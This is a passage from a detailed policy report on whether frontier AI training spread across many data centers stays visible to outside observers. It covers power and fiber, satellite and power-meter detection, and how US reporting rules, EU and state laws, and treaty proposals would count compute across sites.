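Cost is unlikely to stop developers from supplying their own power. Deutscher reports that SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant for the Ohio campus and $4.2 billion on transmission lines, or about $4.7 million per megawatt of IT power in total. Microsoft's Atlanta site costs about $38 million per megawatt including chips, so a dedicated power supply would add roughly an eighth to the cost of a similar project. That is far more than a fiber network would cost, but a developer might still pay it to get a large campus sooner.

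Flexible connections also get more out of the grid. The data center agrees to use less power when the grid is under stress, so the utility can connect it without building enough capacity to supply it fully at those times. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an EPRI program in which Google, Oracle, NVIDIA and several utilities are testing ways to delay computing work and use batteries during those periods. In a separate test, Verrus demonstrated fast reductions in power use with a 70-megawatt data center as its testbed.

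This could favor either size of site. It would make the spare capacity at mid-sized locations usable, as Epoch AI's plan assumes, but it would also let the operator of a site that has 800 megawatts today ask for more. The Verrus test was smaller than even a mid-sized site, so it is limited evidence that a gigawatt campus could do the same. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that advisers to the US energy secretary consider flexibility helpful but not a substitute for power that is always available.

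### Forecasts and the plans of 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI expected companies to build single sites for capacities of up to a gigawatt. It expected them to link sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each for total capacities above 10 gigawatts. The forecast is vague about the range in between, though the article's summary says single sites will likely reach "multi-gigawatt levels" before developers turn to decentralized training.

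The summary has held up better than the one-gigawatt figure. Two sites already have more than a gigawatt of IT power, and five should have 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The 10-gigawatt threshold may also be too low. OpenAI's planned 8 gigawatts of IT capacity in Ohio would need about 10 gigawatts at a single campus, including cooling and power losses. The data center builder Crusoe has designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that it says could grow to 10. Both are still plans, and only the first 800 megawatts in Ohio are scheduled for this decade.

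EPRI forecasts how much power the largest training runs will need, rather than the largest sites. It starts from about 100 megawatts in early 2025, including cooling, and multiplies by 2.2 to 2.9 per year. This gives 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The lower rate is the historical trend, while the higher ones assume that training compute keeps growing as before but runs lengthen more slowly, so developers need more chips at once.

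In 2028, a 2-gigawatt run would fit at Fairwater Wisconsin, which should have at least 2.7 gigawatts including cooling. For a 2030 run, the only known candidate is the Ohio campus. If SB Energy adds capacity there at a steady pace from 2028 to 2032, the campus will have about 5.5 gigawatts including cooling by 2030, enough for the low end of EPRI's range but only a third of the high end. But a site that opens in 2030 might not break ground until 2028, so the lack of a 16-gigawatt site in today's plans is weak evidence that no one will build one.

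The tightest period may come sooner. Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. By late 2027 the example run would need about 1,550 megawatts, slightly more than the 1,531 planned for Colossus 2. A developer whose runs grew that fast would have good reason to link two sites for a year, even if much larger campuses were on the way.

EPRI's report also shows how quickly power forecasts can go out of date. In August 2025, EPRI assumed that the world had about 10 gigawatts of AI data centers and that growth of 60% to 70% per year would bring the total above 100 by 2030. Epoch AI later estimated that the total had reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Some of the gap may come from different definitions. If the total did start at 30, it would reach 100 in 2028 at EPRI's growth rates. Developers as a group have evidently found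 power faster than EPRI expected, which weakens the case that scarcity will soon force them into small sites.

### Serving users and generating answers

AI companies use only part of their computing capacity for pretraining. Much of the rest goes to inference, which means running finished models to answer users. A copy of a model used for inference usually fits on one or a few racks and doesn't exchange gradients with other copies, so a company can put copies wherever it finds power, without special fiber between sites.

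EPRI reports that OpenAI and Google have used similar amounts of power for training and inference in recent years. It also cites a simple model by Epoch AI's researchers in which a developer should spend about equally on both. A developer with 3 gigawatts could therefore have 1.5 gigawatts spread across five mid-sized sites that only serve users. An observer who saw those sites might wrongly suspect a distributed training run.

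Inference also suits the power supplies mid-sized sites are likely to have. eWeek reports that the energy secretary's advisers suggest sending some requests to regions where the grid has spare power, which users would hardly notice if they didn't need an instant answer. A synchronous training run can't move between regions so easily.

It isn't clear that inference will take a growing share of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of computing can do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These figures don't show that companies moved chips from training to inference. If demand for agents had stayed the same, companies would have needed fewer chips to run them.

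Large campuses can also serve users. EPRI notes that Amazon's 2-gigawatt campus for Anthropic could host one enormous training run, but that Amazon might use it for inference or smaller models if such a run proved unnecessary. Companies may build more capacity in one place than any planned run requires, to keep the option of a larger one. Training sites can also switch to serving users as their chips age, so some of today's largest training sites will probably become inference sites.

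With reinforcement learning, even a single training run could be spread across many sites. If the 15-gigawatt run in the example used four-fifths of its computing to generate answers, as INTELLECT-2 did, updating the model would need 3 gigawatts, which would fit on one 4.2-gigawatt site. The other 12 gigawatts could be split among 30 sites of 400 megawatts each.

That is the most plausible way for a frontier run to use dozens of mid-sized sites. However, the ratio comes from a fairly small model, and frontier developers don't publish theirs. A developer with room on its main campus might still generate the answers there, to avoid sending new weights to 30 other sites after every few updates.

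## What outside observers can see when compute is spread out

An outside observer may want to know whether a site exists, how much computing capacity it has, and which training run it serves. If a 10-gigawatt run were spread over 23 sites, observers could find the sites and estimate their capacity almost as easily as before, because sites that large are hard to miss. Linking the sites to a particular run would be much harder, because observers couldn't infer the size of the run from any single site. With 1,000 sites, the buildings would be hard to pick out, but the run would waste most of its computing.

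### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually finds data centers by starting from an announcement, a news story or a social media post and then looking for the site in satellite images, rather than scanning images at random. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large patch of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched Amazon's in Indiana. They came across other Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for parts of Meta's Prometheus cluster.

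Observers can distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory by a combination of features. It has cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation that connects it to the grid. But designs vary by company and country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that substations in hot places such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors, and that even large data centers may look too generic to find unless observers already know roughly where they are.

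The images also don't show which chips are inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other ones. Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a satellite thermal imaging company, published one of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, with heat coming from the cooling systems and substations. An AI site would probably look much the same, since both kinds of chips run day and night.

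### Estimating its capacity

Epoch AI's main way to measure a site is to count its cooling equipment. Its researchers fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and size of its fans. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. It is between 1 and the ratio of facility power to IT power, which Epoch AI usually assumes is 1.2 for Google.

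One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. Under the industry's standard conversion (three gallons per minute per ton of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton), that flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

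The building's IT power would then be between about 175 and 210 megawatts, depending on the overhead. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, a building with 190 megawatts would hold about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

Most estimates are less exact than this one. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4, which here would mean a range of about 135 to 265 megawatts. Judging by the specifications, true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. Where it had other evidence, the model's figures were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those cases, so the model may be less accurate on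 new ones.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's researchers at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much power.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps to catch such mistakes. For the facility power of each building at Abilene, Epoch AI has six sources, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. For Colossus 1 in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The substations there gave a better estimate. The local utility had announced that one would supply 150 megawatts, and another looked about the same size from above, so an analyst could guess 150 for that one too. The utility's later figures were 142 and 150.

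Observers also use satellite images to check company announcements. In April 2025 the builder Khazna reported that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Estimates of a site's power based on permits can also be wrong. Backup generator capacity often matches a site's peak power, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than that.

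### Which run a site serves

None of this evidence identifies the model that a site is training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that an observer would need data center owners to report how they use their computers. Observers may not even be sure who is using a site. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". Epoch AI's definition of a single data center also doesn't require a network between the buildings.

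A power meter could also help observers detect training, because synchronous training makes a site's power use rise and fall with every step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center's power use and looked for this rhythm in five-minute recordings. When the operator did not try to hide anything, they detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using only two meter readings per second.

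At one false alarm per hundred recordings, each site would produce about three false alarms a day, so a monitor would have to combine many recordings before acting. Other work with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. The simulated runs took roughly one second per step, while Llama 3.1 took six, so the method also needs testing on runs with slower steps and in real data centers.

A meter of this kind can show that a site is probably training something, but not which run the site is part of. Two sites in the same synchronous run should speed up and slow down together, so comparing their meters might reveal a connection. This is worth testing, although sites that synchronize rarely wouldn't show this pattern. A monitor would also need meters at both sites, which requires cooperation from the operator or the utility.

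With public evidence alone, an observer can only set limits on the size of a training run, and those limits are further apart when the developer spreads its chips more evenly across sites. In June 2026, Google's largest site had 18% of the company's tracked computing power, so a run that used every tracked site would have been more than five times as large as one that filled only the largest. Meta had 58% of its tracked computing power at Prometheus, so a run that used all its tracked sites would have been only 1.7 times as large as one that filled Prometheus.

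### The smallest recognizable site

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that the smallest AI data center an observer can recognize is about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, though no published study gives a firm figure. The estimate relies mainly on an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

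Those four sites had between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample apparently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can't establish a lower bound, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Cooling towers give a physical reason to expect a limit around there, because they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A 10-megawatt AI data center needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers next to it looks odd. A 1-megawatt site would more likely use the kind of chillers found at hospitals and hotels.

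The Federation of American Scientists' report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. These figures are compatible with the lower 10-megawatt figure, because a classifier only has to judge the images it receives, while Epoch AI has to find the sites first. For a monitor with no tip about where to look, 100 megawatts seems the safer detection threshold to assume.

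Electricity records might reveal some of the smaller sites. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's demand hardly changes. But bitcoin mines, refrigerated buildings and some factories also have steady demand, and utilities would have to share the records.

### Ten gigawatts in 23, 100 or 1,000 sites

Epoch AI's hypothetical network of 23 gas plant sites would have 10 gigawatts of facility power. It would hold about 9 million H100-equivalents, at today's typical 1,200 per megawatt of IT power. The table compares this network with two other arrangements that use the same total power. The last column gives the number of pairs of sites, because an observer might have to check each pair for a connection.

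| Sites | Facility power per site | H100-equivalents per site | Whole run compared with its largest site | Pairs of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 307 to 779 MW | 390,000 on average | 13 times as large | 253 |
| 100 | 100 MW | 89,000 | 100 times as large | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 10 MW | 8,900 | 1,000 times as large | 499,500 |

With 23 sites, observers could still look for all the usual signals, including large cooling systems, substations, generators and permits. They would also have few other sites to rule out. The smallest of the 23 would have about 230 megawatts of IT power. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database total 15.7 gigawatts, of which the five largest account for 4.4 gigawatts. The rest is enough for at most 49 sites of 230 megawatts, so no more than 54 sites in the database can be that large, few enough for a small research team to check them all.

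If the compute were spread across 100 sites, an observer who found them could still recognize most of them. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes a 133-megawatt site, compared with the 74 megawatts of IT power that each of the 100 would have. A satellite image shows cars parked at the entrances of two buildings and colored streaks caused by the motion of many of the cooling fans, so Epoch AI concludes that both buildings are running.

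Epoch AI's database grew from 75 sites in early August to 99 in late November. At that pace, finding another 100 would take more than a year. The database's coverage has still grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that it covered about 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates 46%.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined 10.3 gigawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An agency can evidently find about that many sites of about that size, at least when most owners aren't hiding them. But anyone looking for comparable AI sites would also have to rule out the mines and hundreds of ordinary data centers. Pilz and Heim, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers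 above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

With 1,000 sites, each would be near the limit of what the classifier could recognize. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 megawatts, and a monitor unsure of the exact limit would have to consider many of them. Even so, 1,000 new sites would be about as many as there were above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023, so the industry's total growth would be easy to notice.

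Dividing the computing among many sites could make the total easier to estimate, as long as the sites remain visible. An observer who misses 100 of 1,000 equal sites still counts 90% of the capacity. Errors in the estimates for individual sites also partly cancel out. If each of 23 similar sites has an independent error of the size Epoch AI expects, the total should be within about 7% of the truth four times out of five. The real error would be larger, because a wrong assumption about one company's chips would skew the estimates for all its sites in the same direction.

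Splitting a run across mid-sized sites therefore weakens the third inference the most. An observer could photograph all 23 sites, estimate each one correctly, and still not know whether they were training one model or doing 23 unrelated jobs. Judging by the largest site alone would underestimate the run 13-fold. Adding up all the sites could overestimate it by as much if most of them were being used to answer users' questions.

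The 1,000-site arrangement is also a poor way to train. In Epoch AI's ring, each site's two links carry a combined 12 petabits per second, regardless of the number of sites. The smallest of the 23 sites has network ports for 44 petabits per second. If port capacity scales with power, a 100-megawatt site would have about 14, which is just enough, and a 10-megawatt site would have only 1.4. The developer would have to build separate network hubs or have the sites synchronize rarely. If each site trained its own copy, the rule Epoch AI derived from the DiLoCo experiments implies that training with 1,000 copies would take almost four times as much computing as training with one. The 10 gigawatts would then accomplish about as much as 2.6 gigawatts on one campus.

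### Why a threshold in megawatts ages

Epoch AI projects that Google Omaha's power capacity will grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its computing capacity more than quadruples, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. A monitor who looked only at sites above 400 megawatts would miss Omaha, even though it would have more computing capacity than Meta's 676-megawatt Prometheus has now.

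The power needed for a given amount of computing falls at the same rate. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the largest known site in September 2024, would need about 119 megawatts at Omaha's current ratio and 44 megawatts at the ratio projected for 2028.

More efficient chips also raise the amount of computing that can escape notice. A 10-megawatt site can hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents today. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% per year, a site that size will hold 100,000 in a little over six years.

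How much this matters depends on what the monitor is looking for. The largest training runs have been growing faster than chips improve, so they should remain easy to notice while that continues. But a monitor may instead be worried about a particular dangerous capability. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach it, so the relevant sites would shrink as both chips and algorithms improve.

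### Fiber between sites

New fiber is the best outside evidence that a developer wants distant sites to train together. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that even small sites would need huge amounts of it, and that the construction would be easy to track. This is plausible for Epoch AI's 23 sites, since the ring connecting them would need thousands of kilometers of cable and dozens of amplifier buildings.

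Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. A monitor could also ask suppliers about such purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists suppliers' documents as one source that could reveal undeclared data centers, and the same approach should work for the makers of amplifiers and transceivers.

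However, a developer may not need to lay new cable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites analysis suggesting that large cloud companies could use "dark fibre", the unused fibre-optic cable already in place across the United States. An observer watching for construction would miss this, though the developer would still have to buy equipment to send and amplify the signals.

An observer who finds a network link between two data centers can conclude only that the sites could train a model together. Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Georgia is fast enough for some joint training runs, but the company describes several other uses for it. Cloud companies have connected their data centers for years to serve customers and copy data. To establish that a link carries gradients, an observer would need information about the traffic, which the operator has but satellites can't collect.

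Fiber is a much weaker signal for sites that synchronize rarely, because they could train even Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model with a fraction of one fiber pair. Reinforcement learning can need even less capacity. A lack of wide cables between sites is good evidence against a very large synchronous run, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of joint training.

### Whether large runs will stay traceable

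Researchers who expect large runs to stay traceable, such as Heim and Pilz, mostly rely on governments tracking chip purchases by a few large owners. If a developer rented chips from several cloud companies instead, those companies would have records of its usage and network traffic, and could share them with the government. Seferis and Fist have proposed a way to use cloud providers' data to detect workloads that a customer has split up to avoid regulation, and they report that it worked efficiently against the cases they considered.

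The chip accounts are incomplete, though. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the others, leaving on the order of a million untraced. That is far too few for the 9-million-chip run in the table. But Prometheus has only 770,000 H100-equivalents, so a million untraced chips could in principle support a run close to today's frontier, although they probably belong to many smaller companies.

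People are another source of information. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs to work even if developers spread training over small clusters. They count 529 listed contributors to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. More sites would also mean more construction and maintenance workers who might notice something. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

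Pessimists think the physical evidence will fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the detectability of frontier runs "could erode within a decade" if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites Mueller's broader argument that governing AI computing as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing, which is unrealistic. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to lose the ability to find hidden sites before they lose the ability to track new chips or monitor known sites.

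A decade seems plausible for models of a fixed size, given how much a 10-megawatt site may hold by the early 2030s, but it seems too pessimistic for the frontier. As *Distributed and Decentralised Training* acknowledges, training with less communication doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and the companies with the most chips can adopt the same methods.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason to doubt that reassurance. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that its effects were highly uncertain. The article suggests that it could remove the need for both large facilities and large fiber projects, both of which make frontier training easier to follow. The developer would still need the chips, so a government that tracked purchases would know who had them. But it would need the developer's records, or something equally detailed, to find out how many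 were used to train one model.

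## Rules that count compute by site, by model and by owner

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule for large computing clusters that counted each data center separately. Laws in Europe, California and New York instead count the operations used to train a model, so they apply equally to a run at one site or at 23. But regulators have no independent way to check the developer's count. Several proposed international agreements would add checks. Most of these checks would still work across 23 sites, but most of those that could show which sites are training together are still only designs.

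### The American definition of a cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own conditions, the order covered clusters that met three (Federal Register, 2023). The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

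An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure used in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. Colossus 1, the largest known site in September 2024, had 100,000 and would have fallen about 1% short.

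But the order didn't specify the type of arithmetic. H100s are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and NVIDIA's advertised speeds double again for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Depending on which speed a company used, the threshold ranged from 25,000 to 101,000 chips. Reaching even the highest threshold takes only about 84 megawatts with today's chips, so a typical site in Epoch AI's database would now exceed it.

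In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule that dropped the single-site condition. The draft (Federal Register, 2024) covered any set of machines "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 300 gigabits per second, meaning that if A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the same cluster. It kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but excluded sparse calculations.

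Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. The agency had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so the government did collect some of this information.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. (Notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile identify the revoking order as 14148, not 14179 as in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.)

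### Fairwater and a run on slow links

Together, Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin would have met every condition of the cluster rule except the one requiring a single site. Atlanta's computing power is more than seven times the order's threshold, and Wisconsin's is about four times. The network between them is far faster than 100 gigabits per second. Each site would have been a reportable cluster, so the government would have known about both, but the rule would not have required anyone to report that the two could work as one.

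Under the 2024 draft, data centers linked by fiber across several states would probably have counted as one cluster. The draft doesn't define "data center networking", so a lawyer could argue that the phrase doesn't cover such long links. But BIS's summary of the definition leaves out the words "data center", which suggests that BIS didn't intend such a narrow reading.

Google tested rare synchronization across four regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The test would have met neither the location condition nor the speed condition of the 2023 order. The draft dropped the location condition but still wouldn't have covered the test, because the connections were at least 60 times too slow for its speed condition. The test model was small, so the chips probably fell short of 10²⁰ operations per second as well.

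A much larger run could also stay below the speed limit. Suppose a developer trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 with Google's method, sending one twenty-fourth of the weights at each step and compressing each to 4 bits. With five-second steps, each site would send 53 gigabits per second. Four sites of 300,000 H100-equivalents each would count as four separate clusters under either definition. The method wouldn't keep every run below the limit, because Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need about 2.5 terabits per second.

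The 2023 definition would cover every site in Epoch AI's 23-site plan, because even the smallest would hold over 270,000 H100-equivalents. The owners would have to report all 23, and an official could add them up. If the same chips were spread evenly over 100 sites, each would hold about 89,000 H100-equivalents, which is 12% below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, and the owners would not have to report any of them under the cluster rule.

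The order also had a threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, which applied to American developers wherever the training took place. But for foreign customers of American cloud companies, the interim definition required both 10²⁶ operations and a cluster in a single data center. A foreign customer who used far more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model across two data centers would not have met that definition.

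### Laws that count a model's training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶ and takes effect in January 2027.

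None of these thresholds depends on where the chips are. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would take 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 500 times the American thresholds and 5,000 times the European one, whether it used one site or 100. In principle, the developer can simply add up the operations performed at each site for the same model.

The difficulty is that only the developer has the numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute, or to establish that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. (Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers.)

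Outside observers can't fill this gap, because sites smaller than the ones they can find could reach the thresholds. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, 2,900 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Including their share of servers and networking, they would need about 2.4 megawatts, and a site that small may be indistinguishable from an ordinary building in satellite images. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 29,000 H100s and about 24 megawatts.

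The dependence on self-reporting matters less for the largest developers. Google's tracked sites had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in June 2026, enough for about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. No one seriously doubts that its largest models exceed the thresholds, and Google would gain little by denying it. Self-reporting is a bigger problem with a smaller developer near the threshold, or with a developer that wants to keep a particular model secret.

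Splitting the work can also make the correct total debatable. In INTELLECT-2, four-fifths of the computing went into generating answers for reinforcement learning. California's definition includes reinforcement learning but doesn't spell out whether that covers generating the answers. For a run with the same proportions, counting that work would make the total five times as large.

Developers have other ways to stay below a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model to a new one, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more compute when the model answers questions. None of these requires a second site. A law that counts all of a model's training, including fine-tuning, would cover only some of them.

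### Counting by owner

Rules based on ownership would count all of a company's chips, wherever they are, so splitting a run among 23 sites would not change the total. Heim and Pilz's argument in Transformer that large runs will stay traceable depends on such a count.

But the company that owns the chips is often not the one that develops the models. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene, and three companies share SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. A count by owner would include computing power under Oracle that Oracle doesn't use to train frontier models. It would also leave out most of what Anthropic uses, because Anthropic relies on sites belonging to Amazon and SpaceXAI. The government would need to see leases as well as purchases.

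Counting compute by owner also gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, since a company with two million chips may be using them for one model or for 50. A useful record for multi-site training would list each large run, the sites it used, and the number of chips and hours at each. An auditor could then check whether the hours listed for all the runs at a site add up to the site's total. If they did, hiding a large run would require false entries at every site it used.

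*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar system, a registry in which data center operators log every workload with its purpose and size. It warns that operators could probably falsify a registry with so little detail, because no one would re-run the workloads to check them.

### What the treaty proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. The table shows how many of the eight include each measure. The readiness column follows *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, except for network taps, which that paper doesn't rate. It calls a measure deployable if working prototypes or production systems exist, and near-term if it needs engineering but no basic research.

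| Measure | Proposals that include it | Readiness | With 23 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 | Deployable | Works, with more inspectors |
| Register of chip locations | 7 of 8 | Near-term | Works, at little extra cost |
| Reports of computing use | 5 of 8 | Deployable for cloud records | Works if cloud companies pool their records |
| Limits on bandwidth or delay | 5 of 8 | Speculative on chips, near-term for outside equipment | Slows synchronous runs, hardly affects rare merging |
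| Monitoring outside the chip, including network taps | 4 of 8 | Design only, for taps | Works, but may need enormous storage |
| Re-running declared work | 3 of 8 | Needs research | Works on samples |

A measure can be "deployable" without anyone having tried it on this problem. Cloud companies already keep usage records for billing, and arms inspectors have visited other kinds of facilities for decades, but no one appears to have published a test of any of these measures on a frontier training run that spans several sites.

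### A treaty draft that counts linked chips together

The fullest treaty text comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

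Their definition of a cluster closes the gap in the American one. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together." Google's run over slow connections and a group of volunteers training over the internet would both count under the last condition. However, an inspector can apply that condition only after finding out what the chips are doing.

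The size limit makes this problem less important for big sites. Each of Epoch AI's 23 sites would exceed the limit more than 17,000 times over, so inspectors would cover them all whether or not they were linked. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, so a legal run would not need 23 sites, and multi-site training would matter mainly as a way to cheat on the treaty.

The most obvious way to cheat is to combine many groups of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that one group would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred groups training together and merging only rarely would take about a week, plus the time spent merging. To make this harder, the draft also limits each unmonitored group's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Training Llama 3.1 required roughly 20 bytes per parameter, and at that rate a group at the limit could hold a copy of a model with about 64 billion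 parameters. A group could still train smaller models, and a developer could split a larger one among several groups with pipeline parallelism.

### Declarations and inspections

The MIRI draft would require each country to submit a register of its chips within 120 days and update it every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects. Listing the interconnects is especially useful for monitoring multi-site training, since inspectors could see which sites to examine together. Countries would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and could not spread them over so many places that monitoring became infeasible.

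Twenty-three sites would be few by the standards of other treaties. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START I arms treaty. A hundred AI sites should also be manageable, but 1,000 would exceed the number the nuclear agency monitors.

The cost would be small too. If each site needed 30 permanent inspectors at $300,000 a year each, including expenses, inspecting 23 sites would cost about $200 million a year, compared with roughly $280 billion to build and equip data centers on this scale.

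*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical inspection as an established but invasive way to check where chips are. It rates remote video inspection as relatively established, and invasive mainly while inspectors set up the equipment. Video could make many sites cheaper to monitor, but inspectors who can see which chips are in a building still can't tell from the video what the chips are computing.

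Occasional visits would be less effective at linked sites because a developer could easily move work between them, even though chips are hard to move. If inspectors arrived in Georgia, a developer could pause a forbidden run there and continue it in Wisconsin, since each site has a complete copy of the model. Inspectors would need to visit all the linked sites at once or stay at them permanently. The MIRI draft provides for continuous access at first.

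### Registers of chips

A chip register would track each chip from the factory to a declared site and eventually to its destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as practical because so few factories make advanced chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it remains workable even if the agreement covers much smaller clusters. Because the register counts chips, the number of sites hardly affects its cost.

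A country could check the chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. At the speed of light in fiber, a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometers from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

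This method should easily distinguish Chicago from Virginia. It would be less useful for Google's campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, some of which are only 24 kilometers apart. Light covers that distance and back in a quarter of a millisecond, and ordinary equipment delays could easily be longer.

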